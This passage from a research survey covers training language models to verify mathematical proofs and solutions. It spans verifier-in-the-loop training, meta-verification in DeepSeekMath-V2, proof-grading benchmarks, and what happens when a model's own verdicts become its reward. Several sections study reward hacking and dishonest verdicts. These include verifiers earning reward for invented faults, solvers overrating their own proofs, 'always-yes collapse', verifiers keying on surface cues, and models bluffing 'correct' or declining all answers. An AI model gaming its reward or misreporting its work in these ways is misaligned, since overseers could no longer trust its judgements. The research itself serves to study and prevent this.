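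*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined the scores of several weak verifiers. With 8-billion-parameter models both generating and verifying solutions, the system came within 1.6% of a majority vote among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Training the solver inside the loop

A solver trained only on single attempts has not been trained to use criticism, so Wu and Raghunathan also trained the solver inside the loop, which they call verifier-in-the-loop training. The solver writes a solution, the STV verifier criticises it, and the solver revises it over several rounds. An automatic checker then scores the last solution, and the reward updates the solver while the verifier stays fixed.

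The starting model was a Qwen3-8B that had already trained with ordinary RLVR until it stopped improving. Training inside the loop raised its accuracy on the hard set from 36.7% to 47.7% on the first attempt, before any verifier had read the solution. Using the same computing time for more ordinary RLVR closed none of that gap.

The researchers then compared variants of the training to see whether the gain depended on reference solutions. In the "self-verification" variant, the untrained model criticised its own solutions during training. "Prefix-conditioning", an alternative without a loop, puts the beginning of a reference solution in the solver's prompt. The accuracies below are lower than those above, probably because they cover a harder mix of problems.

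| Further training after RLVR | Uses reference solutions | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with self-verification | No | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Prefix-conditioning | Yes | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with the STV verifier | Yes | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The loop without a trained verifier produced 6.1 points of the 7.5-point first-attempt gain. The trained verifier helped more when the solver could keep revising, adding 3.9 points after 20 rounds.

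The loop may help partly by making it less common for every attempt in a group to fail, since GRPO learns nothing from such a group. If revision raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 10%, the share of groups of eight with no right solution falls from about 66% to 43%. Maniparambil and colleagues addressed the same problem with critiques that show the solver which part of a failed solution to change. They tested four logic puzzles that a 7-billion-parameter model had never solved in 64 attempts. Ordinary GRPO solved one, and training with critiques solved two of the other three. Four puzzles and one run of each method are weak evidence, but in a larger test with 320 training puzzles, critiques raised accuracy on bigger, unfamiliar puzzles by 5.5 points over GRPO.

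A solver's training also affected how it could best use extra attempts. For the original Qwen3-8B and the solver trained in the loop, revising one solution worked better than drawing new ones and letting the verifier choose. Drawing new solutions worked better for the solver with only ordinary RLVR, apparently because that training had rewarded first attempts and had never taught it to use feedback. Revision did not make the solver's answers too uniform. The chance that at least one of several loops would reach the right answer generally rose over the first ten rounds. With many loops, it eventually peaked, and the peak came later on harder problems.

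### Dependence on references and checkable answers

STV needs a reference solution for every training problem and an automatic checker for the verdict reward. Training the solver in the loop also requires an automatic checker for the final solution. Competition mathematics has reference solutions and automatic checkers, but a mathematical proof often has no final answer to match, and an open research question has no reference solution.

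Other information can replace a reference. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains a critic to judge proposed changes to machine-learning systems, and includes the measured outcome of the experiment in its teacher's prompt. This works where an experiment can settle the question, but it may reward hindsight. In one example, the teacher dismissed a change when it was not given the outcome, but when it was, it offered a mechanism that would explain the improvement. That explanation may be true, but the measurement is evidence only that the change worked.

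A critic can also look for the failing step in a solution without a reference answer, as the one in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does. To check without human labels that it flags the right step, the researchers had a model finish partial solutions. If the flagged step is the error, the model should succeed less often when it continues from just after that step than from just before it. The critic passed this test, and it wrongly reported no error in only 9.6% of failed solutions.

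They then used the critic's scores to reward a solver. On the full set of training problems from the MATH benchmark, this reward worked as well as the answer key. On 1,758 problems that the solver mostly failed, it still improved the solver, but less than the answer key did and more slowly.

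## Can a model learn to check its own written proofs?

A proof written in prose has no final answer that a program can compare with a reference. Lean can check a formal proof, but translating a prose proof into Lean takes expert effort. Mathematicians can grade prose proofs themselves, so they can check whether a model's judgement of a proof is right. This makes prose proofs a good test of whether a model can learn to judge work that no program can mark. Checking proofs also has practical value. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems now prove long-standing open problems and that checking their proofs is becoming a bottleneck.

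One proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n rewrites the expression as n(n + 1), a product of two consecutive numbers, one of which must be even. Another calculates the value for n from 1 to 10, gets an even number each time, and concludes that the claim is true. Both proofs reach a true conclusion without arithmetic errors, but the second does not cover n = 11, so a grader has to read the argument to mark it correctly.

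Expert graders do not always agree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators graded 48 proofs from 0 to 7 points. Their grades matched on 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the score

In November 2025, the company DeepSeek released a large model that both writes proofs and judges them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

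The verifier reads the problem, the proof and these criteria. It writes an analysis of any faults it finds, followed by a score. If the analysis is in the required format, the verifier's reward is

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

The proof that checks only ten cases should get a 0. Suppose the verifier gives it a 0 but bases that score on the false statement that 7² + 7, which is 56, is odd. The verifier still receives the full reward because its score is correct. The same could happen with an invented fault in the pump problem.

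Shao and colleagues fixed this with meta-verification, which judges whether the faults named in an analysis exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses on this question, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades, then used it to train the verifier with a new reward:

verifier reward = (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × critique quality

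If the meta-verifier gives the claim about 7² + 7 a quality of 0, the verifier now gets no reward, even though it scored the proof correctly. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the proof scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise may therefore come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, not from writing better critiques.

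Confirming a fault that someone has named, or meta-verification, is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues report that models also learn it from fewer samples. They trained a single model that could do both.

MiniMax's *MaxProof*, from another Chinese company, rewards critiques with a sum instead of a product:

verifier reward = 0.7 × match with the known errors + 0.3 × match with the known verdict

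A panel of leading models supplied the known errors and verdicts. Under this formula, a verifier that reports a nonexistent error but reaches the right verdict still receives 0.3, whereas under DeepSeek's it can receive nothing. Both approaches reward a finished critique, while learning critiques from reference solutions requires a reference solution in a teacher's prompt.

### A solver that grades its own proof

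Shao and colleagues then used the trained verifier as the reward for training a solver. They first asked the solver to write a proof and assess it in the same answer. The solver tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws in them. It could use outside criticism, but it did not criticise its own work as rigorously as the verifier did.

They therefore included self-assessment in the reward. Each answer contains a proof and the solver's analysis and score of that proof, and the reward is

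0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (verdict accuracy × critique quality)

The verifier scores the proof. Verdict accuracy is 1 minus the difference between that score and the score the solver gave itself, and meta-verification determines the critique quality. The table gives some examples.

| Proof score | Solver's own score | Critique quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
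| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The solver earns a reward of 1 for a perfect proof that it recognises as perfect, and 0.76 for a perfect proof with a poor self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the solver critiques it honestly and accurately, and nothing if the solver calls it perfect. The solver cannot gain by writing bad proofs and admitting their flaws, because every flawed proof earns less than 0.76.

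The formula also sets a sensible threshold for approval. Suppose a solver thinks that its proof is perfect with probability p and otherwise worthless, and that its critique will be equally good either way. Calling the proof perfect adds 0.24p to its expected reward and calling it worthless adds 0.24(1 − p), so approval earns more reward only when p is above one half. In *FABSVer*, approval earned more whenever p was above one third.

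The solver's best strategy under this reward is to look for flaws in its proof and fix them before giving a final answer. But the solver learns to match the verifier's judgement rather than an expert's, so the verifier has to keep improving along with the solver.

### Labelling proofs without experts

In each round of training, the researchers first trained the verifier, then started the solver from the verifier's weights and trained it to write proofs. The next round's verifier started from a model that combined both skills.

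As the solver got better, its mistakes became harder to spot, and experts needed more time to label them. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by giving them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes several meta-verifications, and the analysis counts as valid only if most of them confirm the fault.
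3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The remaining proofs are too uncertain to label, so the developers discard them or send them to experts.

For example, suppose that five of eight analyses give the ten-case proof a 1, two give it a 0 for checking only ten cases, and one gives it a 0 for the arithmetic at n = 7. A majority vote would label the proof correct. If two valid analyses are enough to set the label, the automatic procedure labels it 0, because meta-verification confirms the objection about checking only ten cases and rejects the one about arithmetic.

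This procedure replaced expert labels completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figure. Its main weakness is in the fourth step, where a flawed proof enters the training data labelled as perfect if every analysis misses the flaw.

### Which results came from experts

Some of the published results for DeepSeekMath-V2 come from its own verifier and others from human graders.

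| Test | Result | Who scored the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 91 private problems at the level of China's national high-school league | Higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Scores rose as the model made up to seven revisions | Its own verifier |
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
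| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Ahead of Google's gold-medal system on the easier half and competitive with it on the harder half | DeepSeek's experts |

The first two results are weak evidence, because the solver was trained to satisfy the verifier that scored it and the rival models were not. The expert scores are much stronger evidence. The best human score on the 2024 Putnam was 90.

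The three contest results also required a lot of computing power. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems across the three contests.

The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, while on the other problems the model typically identified real faults in its own proof. This is good evidence that it could tell finished proofs from unfinished ones on competition problems, though 24 problems is a small sample. Because the results come from the whole system, they don't show how much the self-grading part of the reward contributed.

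### Can general models reject a bad proof?

University mathematics is a broader test. For *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026), Kong and colleagues had experts grade 888 model-written proofs at the undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. The experts read each proof to the end, because the first error is often easy to repair and a later one may be fatal. The researchers then prompted general models to judge the same proofs. In the table, a rejection counts as "for the right reasons" if the model's explanation also matched the expert's.

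| Model | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion parameters | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7% |

Even the strictest models accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5's strictness also led it to reject 95 valid proofs, 94 of them over trivial matters such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation.

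Being able to write proofs helps a model with only part of checking them. On 31 problems where Kong and colleagues could compare writing with checking, models that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78). But writing skill correlated only weakly with overall checking skill (0.21), because some of the best writers also rejected many valid proofs.

The researchers trained their own verifier from Intern-S2-Preview, the weakest judge in the table. They tested each addition to the training on 94 held-out proofs. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either is low.

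| Verifier | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs rejected | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the critique as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert-annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Accept only if eight passes agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
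| *GPT-5.5 for comparison* | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

A separate model compared each critique with the expert's annotation to determine the reward. The expert's notes make this comparison easy, and the model agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Compared with rewarding verdicts alone, rewarding critiques increased the share of invalid proofs that were rejected by about five percentage points, without causing more valid proofs to be rejected.

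The researchers used about 2,000 expert annotations in total. They had chosen difficult proofs, most of which contained errors, so the verifier became too likely to reject proofs. To correct this, they had the models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them using the experts' corrections. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the repairs, which yielded about 1,200 more valid proofs. This step raised the combined score more than any other.

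The final score of 82.1 compares well with GPT-5.5's 70.6, but it comes from a small test. The verifier had probably trained on other proofs of some of the same problems, so the test is stronger evidence that it can judge new proofs than that it can judge proofs of new problems.

Newer general models are also better at judging proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1, with only a prompt, averaged 85.4% across valid and invalid olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench.

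### Cheaper labels from models that agree

Expert annotation is expensive, so Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, tried to get most of their labels from models. They had several models produce proofs for problems from olympiads and the Putnam contest. The models wrote some proofs from scratch, reworded correct ones, and filled in key steps that the researchers had removed from a reference proof. This last method produced subtle gaps that looked more like human mistakes.

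Three models then gave five judgements on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five agreed. They sorted these into batches by problem source, writing method and model, had people check a sample from each batch, and threw out any batch where people disagreed with the models too often. They kept 18 of 30 batches, in which people agreed with the labels 94.3% of the time on average. This produced 20,904 training examples with less than 100 hours of human checking, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours to check every proof by hand.

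Requiring all three models to agree makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the proofs they disagree on, which are probably among the most instructive. If all three miss a flaw, the proof enters the data as correct unless a human happens to check it. At 94.3% agreement, about one label in 18 is likely to be wrong.

Rewarding the verifier according to whether its verdict was right or wrong also made training unstable. A verifier that guesses is right about half the time, so incoherent reasoning often earns a reward. Repeated phrases and abrupt verdicts appeared first, and the verifier's output often became incoherent within five to ten training steps. The researchers fixed this by having another model check the reasoning for such signs, without judging the mathematics, and cancel the reward if it found any. In one stretch of training, this model flagged only 0.6–2.0% of outputs.

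The second problem came from how the training algorithm handles the length of answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every answer the same total influence, so each word in a short answer counts for more. Early in training, the verifier's approvals were short, while its rejections were long because they had to locate a flaw. GRPO therefore reinforced short approvals until the verifier wrote almost no reasoning. Giving every word equal influence instead led to long, repetitive answers.

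Yang, Wang and colleagues mixed the two rules, with a weight of 0.6 on GRPO's and 0.4 on equal weight per word. For answers of 100 and 900 words, GRPO splits the influence 50–50, equal weight per word splits it 10–90, and the mixture splits it 34–66.

On 238 human-graded proofs, training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter verifier from 71.6% to 76.8% and that of a 32-billion-parameter verifier from 72.5% to 82.4%. A verifier that accepted every proof would have scored 59%. But the smaller verifier still accepted about 43% of the flawed proofs.

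A different 8-billion-parameter verifier, trained on about 3,000 expert-labelled proofs, scored higher on the benchmark those proofs came from, 82.0% against 75.7%. But it scored only 64.6% on the 238 proofs, below the model that both verifiers started from. Each verifier did best on proofs like those it was trained on, so a high score on one collection of proofs is weak evidence that a verifier will do well on another.

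### Proofs with flaws inserted on purpose

Adding a mistake to a proof is easier than finding one, so a developer can have a model add errors to a correct proof and get a flawed proof with a known label. Ospanov and colleagues do this in a method called TROJAN. They give Claude Opus 4.6 a problem, a correct solution, a marking scheme and a target grade. Claude writes a proof with errors meant to lower it to that grade. It then criticises and revises the proof until it judges twice in a row that the errors match the grade, for at most five rounds.

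Two experts checked a sample of 50 such proofs. The target grade matched the experts' grade for 67% of them and was within one point for 83%.

The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on these proofs. They measured agreement with the grades on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two human experts agree at about 0.76.

| Model | With reference solution and marking scheme, before | After | With neither, before | After |
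|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

Training on proofs with inserted flaws clearly helped when the verifier could compare a proof with a correct solution. Without a correct solution, agreement stayed close to chance. The larger model's grades became less harsh, moving from 3.4 points too low on average to 0.2 points too high, but it could not tell good proofs from bad ones. These models answered without a reasoning phase, so models that work through the proof first might do better.

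Inserted errors may also differ from the ones a solver makes when trying to be correct. LeanPRM collects natural errors instead. A model writes a proof in numbered sentences and pairs each sentence with a formal step in Lean, without seeing whether the formal steps pass. Lean then checks the steps in order. Sentences before the first failed step are labeled "correct", and the sentence paired with that step and all later ones are labeled "incorrect". Another model reviews each failure and discards those caused only by the formal syntax.

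This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps and no human annotation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used them to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier that reads only the prose. They also trained the same model on PRM800K, which contains human-labelled steps from solutions to short-answer problems. On IMO-GradingBench, training on the Lean labels raised the average of the verifier's accuracy on valid and invalid proofs from 53.8% to 66.4%, while training on the human labels raised it to 57.0%.

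However, the Lean labels are noisy. For each of the two most common types of mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps and judged 13 sound. Many were correct steps whose formal version had failed, so the verifier learned to reject some valid ones. The method also has to start from theorems already stated in Lean.

### What does a proof verifier learn?

A verifier can become more accurate at grading proofs without understanding them any better. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple rule, tested on an expert-labelled set of proofs. The rule rejects any proof that mentions a triangle and accepts the rest only if they contain a row of three hyphens. It was right 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often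 got geometry wrong, and because the OpenAI models that wrote the most correct proofs used hyphens to separate sections.

The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on about 3,000 of these proofs, rewarding it when its verdict matched the expert's. They tested it on proofs from recent competitions and on solutions to problems with a known numerical answer. For each of these problems, half of the solutions had the right answer, so judging by topic or style could do no better than chance.

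| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs | Accepted proofs that are valid | 22.9% | 54.0% |
| Competition proofs | Valid proofs accepted | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Solutions with known answers | Accepted solutions with the right answer | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with known answers | Right answers accepted | 67.4% | 17.2% |

Training more than doubled the share of accepted proofs that were valid. It also made the verifier much stricter on the solutions, which may be reasonable because a poor argument can lead to a right answer. But 37% of the solutions the trained verifier accepted had wrong answers, so they could not be valid, and this share was barely lower than before training. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the verifier had learned to recognise poor proof-writing, such as missing justifications, more than to follow the mathematics.

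They worked with a small set of proofs and rewarded only the verdict. DeepSeek trained on far more data, rewarded the critiques too, and had experts confirm its contest results, so this finding may not apply to DeepSeekMath-V2. But it is a good reason to doubt a verifier when the only evidence for it is a higher score on proofs like those it trained on.

### How much do repeated checks add?

DeepSeek and Kong et al. both accept a proof only if many passes of the verifier approve it. How much this helps depends on whether the passes make their mistakes independently.

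Suppose a single pass misses a flaw 40% of the time. If eight passes are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. Now suppose that in one bad proof out of ten, the flaw is one that the verifier cannot see at all, perhaps because it believes a false lemma. Passes on the other nine remain independent. The share of bad proofs that survive k passes is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4ᵏ

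| Number of passes | Bad proofs accepted if every flaw is visible | Bad proofs accepted if one in ten has an invisible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 10% |
| 64 | practically none | 10% |

In the second case, going from 8 passes to 64 takes eight times as much compute and gains almost nothing. The same effect appears in the earlier model of verifier cascades, where the chance of a false acceptance depends on the answer.

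The results for *AdvancedMathBench* look much more like the second case. One pass of the trained verifier accepted 23.0% of invalid proofs, and the rule of eight passes accepted 15.0%. Eight independent passes would have accepted less than 0.001%. The figures fit a verifier that always misses the flaw in 15% of invalid proofs and catches the others about 91% of the time on each pass. The verdicts on valid proofs were just as consistent. One pass accepted 81.4% of them and eight passes accepted 79.4%, whereas eight independent passes would have accepted only 19%.

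If only 10 of 100 candidate proofs for a hard problem are valid, a verifier that accepts all the valid proofs and 10% of the invalid ones would accept 19 proofs, and 9 of those would be wrong.

Requiring many approvals can also reject valid proofs. If each pass wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, the proof survives eight passes 66% of the time and 64 passes less than 4% of the time. DeepSeek's rule of 64 approvals can work only if its verifier rarely reports nonexistent faults, and meta-verification trains it to avoid reporting them.

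Checking a proof in different ways helps more than repeating the same check. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reject a proof if any pass finds a flaw. (Heimdall uses a different rule, also called pessimistic verification, to choose answers.) They found that a majority vote hardly helped, because often only a minority of passes find the flaw. In their best version, the verifier first reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half and each quarter, for up to seven checks. On 300 olympiad proofs, this cut the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted from about a third to 16%, but it also cut the share of valid proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

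Some of the proofs that the verifiers seemed to reject wrongly were in fact invalid. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and the human graders had passed, and found that 10 contained a critical error. The same was true of 8 out of 10 proofs for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 1 out of 20 for a smaller Qwen3 model, and 18 of that model's other objections were nonsense. Expert labels therefore make the strongest verifiers look less accurate than they are, and a developer who trains on such labels penalises the verifier for finding errors that the graders missed.

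Verifiers that work in different ways also share fewer mistakes. In *Theoria* (2026), a step-by-step checker and two judges that read whole solutions were about equally precise but failed on different problems. In 87% of the cases where at least one of the three erred, another gave the right verdict.

*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes three attempts by a group of AI agents to solve an open problem. With a single verifier, the group would have announced a solution each time, but a second model's objection blocked the announcement. No expert has determined whether the three proofs were wrong. The study also could not separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of taking a second sample from the same model.

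## What goes wrong when a model's own verdicts become its reward?

Most of the training methods described so far base every reward on labels from outside the model. A developer who has no checker can instead use the model's own verdict to reward its solution. DeepSeek did a version of this for proofs, with a verifier trained on expert labels and checked by meta-verification. In the simplest version, one model writes a solution, judges it, and trains on that judgement without any outside labels.

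A small change in the reward shows why this is risky. As before, let s be the share of solutions that are right, p the chance that the verifier passes a right solution, and q the chance that it passes a wrong one. The average rewards are

reward for verdicts, set by outside labels = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

reward for solutions, set by the model's own verdicts = s × p + (1 − s) × q

Rewards from outside labels and rewards from the model's own verdicts differ only in how they treat wrong solutions. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier passes 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. With outside labels, the verifier's average reward is 0.78, and it would fall to 0.60 if the verifier passed everything. With its own verdicts, the model's average reward for its solutions is 0.70, and it would rise to 1.00 if the verifier passed everything. Improving the solver from 60%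 to 70% right would raise this reward only to 0.75.

### How approval feeds on itself

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at the AI company Cohere. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". A program can check requirements like these, so they could measure real progress, but they did not use the program's results in the reward.

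Another model, DeepSeek-R1, first turned each prompt into a fixed checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. A verifier then answered the questions one at a time, and the response earned

soft reward = items judged satisfied ÷ items on the checklist

Three bullet points about Paris that do mention travel would satisfy two of three items and earn 2/3. An all-or-nothing reward would give them zero, the same score as a response that ignored the prompt.

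Splitting the judgement into checklist items also reduces noise, because mistakes on separate items partly average out. If the verifier's errors on K items are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K), or about 0.03 for eight items, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. However, incomplete responses get some reward. A longer checklist also can't correct a verifier that is lenient on every item, because errors in the same direction don't average out.

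The method worked well with a separate verifier. With a 20-billion-parameter verifier from OpenAI, 500 training steps raised the model's score from 73.9% to 84.2% on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Judging each response as a whole instead of against a checklist raised it to only 80.8%. With a 120-billion-parameter verifier, the two approaches scored about the same (85.0% and 85.6%), so the checklist helped more when the verifier was weaker.

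The researchers then had Command R7B judge its own responses, with the same weights in both roles. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this failure "always-yes collapse" and give two causes. First, the verifier starts with the same biases as the solver, so it is most likely to be overconfident about the responses that the solver writes most easily. Second, sharing weights means that training can raise the reward by changing either role. With a separate verifier, the reward rises only when the solver writes responses that the verifier already scores highly. With shared weights, it also rises when the model becomes more likely to answer "yes", and nothing in the training algorithm favors improving the responses instead. Once the model approves nearly everything, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

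Another run helps to separate the two causes by using an unchanging copy of the starting model as the verifier. This verifier could not become more lenient, so the score did not collapse, but it did not improve either. The score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. The copy may have shared the solver's blind spots or simply been a weak judge, and the experiment does not show which.

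### Holding the verifier in place

Dash and colleagues added three safeguards to the shared-weight version. The verifier answers each checklist question several times, and an item passes only if at least 75% of the answers are "yes". A response that passes every item gets a reward of 1, and any other response gets only part of its soft reward.

The second safeguard is to train the verifier as well as the solver. Some of its training examples have known labels from an outside source, which set the meaning of "satisfied". Others are the solver's recent responses, labelled by the verifier's own votes. A response with at least 75% "yes" votes becomes a positive example, one with at most 37.5% becomes a negative example, and the rest are not used for training.

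The third is a penalty on saying "yes" too often. It applies to responses that failed at least one item, and there to every item that drew at least one "yes" vote. The full objective is

total = solver's reward + λv × verifier's reward − λp × rate of "yes" on those items

where λv and λp set the strength of the two additions. The table compares the versions.

| Who judges the responses | Training steps | IFEval score |
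|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, labelled examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| The same with the solver's recent responses added | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same with 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate 20-billion-parameter verifier | 200 | 82.4% |
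| Rule-based program | 200 | 87.2% |

The safeguards turned a loss into a gain of about three points, but a separate verifier achieved a much larger gain. The runs with safeguards lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would still have worked at step 400, when the score without them had fallen by 19 points. The study also covers only one model and one kind of task.

The safeguards also have a gap. If the model wrongly approves every item of a response, the response appears to be a complete success, so the penalty skips it and the approvals enter the verifier's training data as positive examples. Only the outside labels can correct such an error, so the method still depends on labels, though for a fixed set of examples and not for each new response.

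### Collapse into rejection

A penalty on approval can also be too strong. In the table, the stronger penalty gave the lower score, and Dash and colleagues suggest that it suppressed approvals the solver needed to learn from. If a verifier gets more reward for rejecting, it will learn to reject everything. PAG's verifier did this when it was given credit for the second attempt that followed a verdict of "wrong".

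Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out how rewards determine which behavior a model learns. They trained two small code models to judge short Python functions, half of them correct and half with an inserted bug. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, or answer "correct" with no evidence. A program can confirm a failing input, but tests can't prove that a function has no bugs. The researchers therefore gave a fixed reward b for every answer of "correct", even when the function was buggy, as if the tests had missed every bug. An answer of "buggy" earned r if the function failed on the given input and nothing otherwise.

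Suppose a model finds a working input in a share p of its attempts on buggy functions (p here is this success rate, not the pass rate above). Calling such a function "buggy" earns p × r on average, and calling it "correct" earns b for certain. GRPO reinforces whichever earns more within a group of answers, so honest verdicts should survive when

p × r ÷ b > 1

For the first model, p was 0.735 and b was 0.3, so r had to exceed about 0.41. The table shows both models at the end of training. Its second measure covers correct functions, because a model that called every function buggy would get a perfect score on the first.

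| p × r ÷ b | Qwen2.5-Coder: buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct | Phi-3.5: buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Just below the threshold, both models accepted nearly everything. At a ratio of 3, they found most bugs but rejected about half of the correct functions, even though they were never rewarded for calling a correct function buggy. The cause is again shared weights. An update that makes "buggy" more likely on one function makes it more likely on others, and when the reward is high enough, this spillover outweighs the opposing updates from correct functions. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated from the models' gradients (the weight changes that each example produces) that this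 would happen near a ratio of 2.2. In the one run that trained only on buggy functions, nothing opposed the spillover, and the share of correct functions that the model called correct fell from 80% to 0% within 30 steps.

The same spillover works the other way early in training. Correct functions push the model towards "correct", and buggy functions feel part of that push. The condition for honesty to rise from the first step is therefore stricter:

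p̃ × r ÷ b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on the functions where the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the push from the correct functions, which shrinks as the model's verdicts on those functions settle. At a ratio of 1.25, the first model's share of bugs caught dropped to zero, which would have looked permanent at step 30, but it recovered to 39% by step 100.

The same rule applies to declining to answer. In another experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for a right answer to a grade-school math problem, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, where p is the probability of a right answer. At p = 0.701, this holds for penalties below about 2.3. After training with a quarter of that threshold penalty, the model declined 1–3% of problems. With four times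 the threshold, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

The threshold can change during training, because a model can get better at finding bugs or solving problems. Bottman and Oblomkov showed that this matters by training models on logic puzzles with two different rewards. The first was given for an honest verdict only when a checker accepted its supporting evidence. The second was given at random, with the same average at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts dipped and then recovered to 68–85% in all four runs with the checker, but collapsed in all four runs with random rewards. With the checker, the model's evidence improved until honest verdicts earned more reward than bluffing.

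This suggests starting with a generous reward and reducing it later. On a harder version of the puzzles, the share of honest verdicts in three runs at a ratio of 0.92 fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. Three other runs used the same rewards but started from a model already trained under a stricter reward for valid evidence, and they ended at 78–82%.

A model whose verdicts have collapsed may still be able to tell right from wrong, even if it approves everything. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training, then applied it to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle of each type, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

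### Random errors and learnable errors

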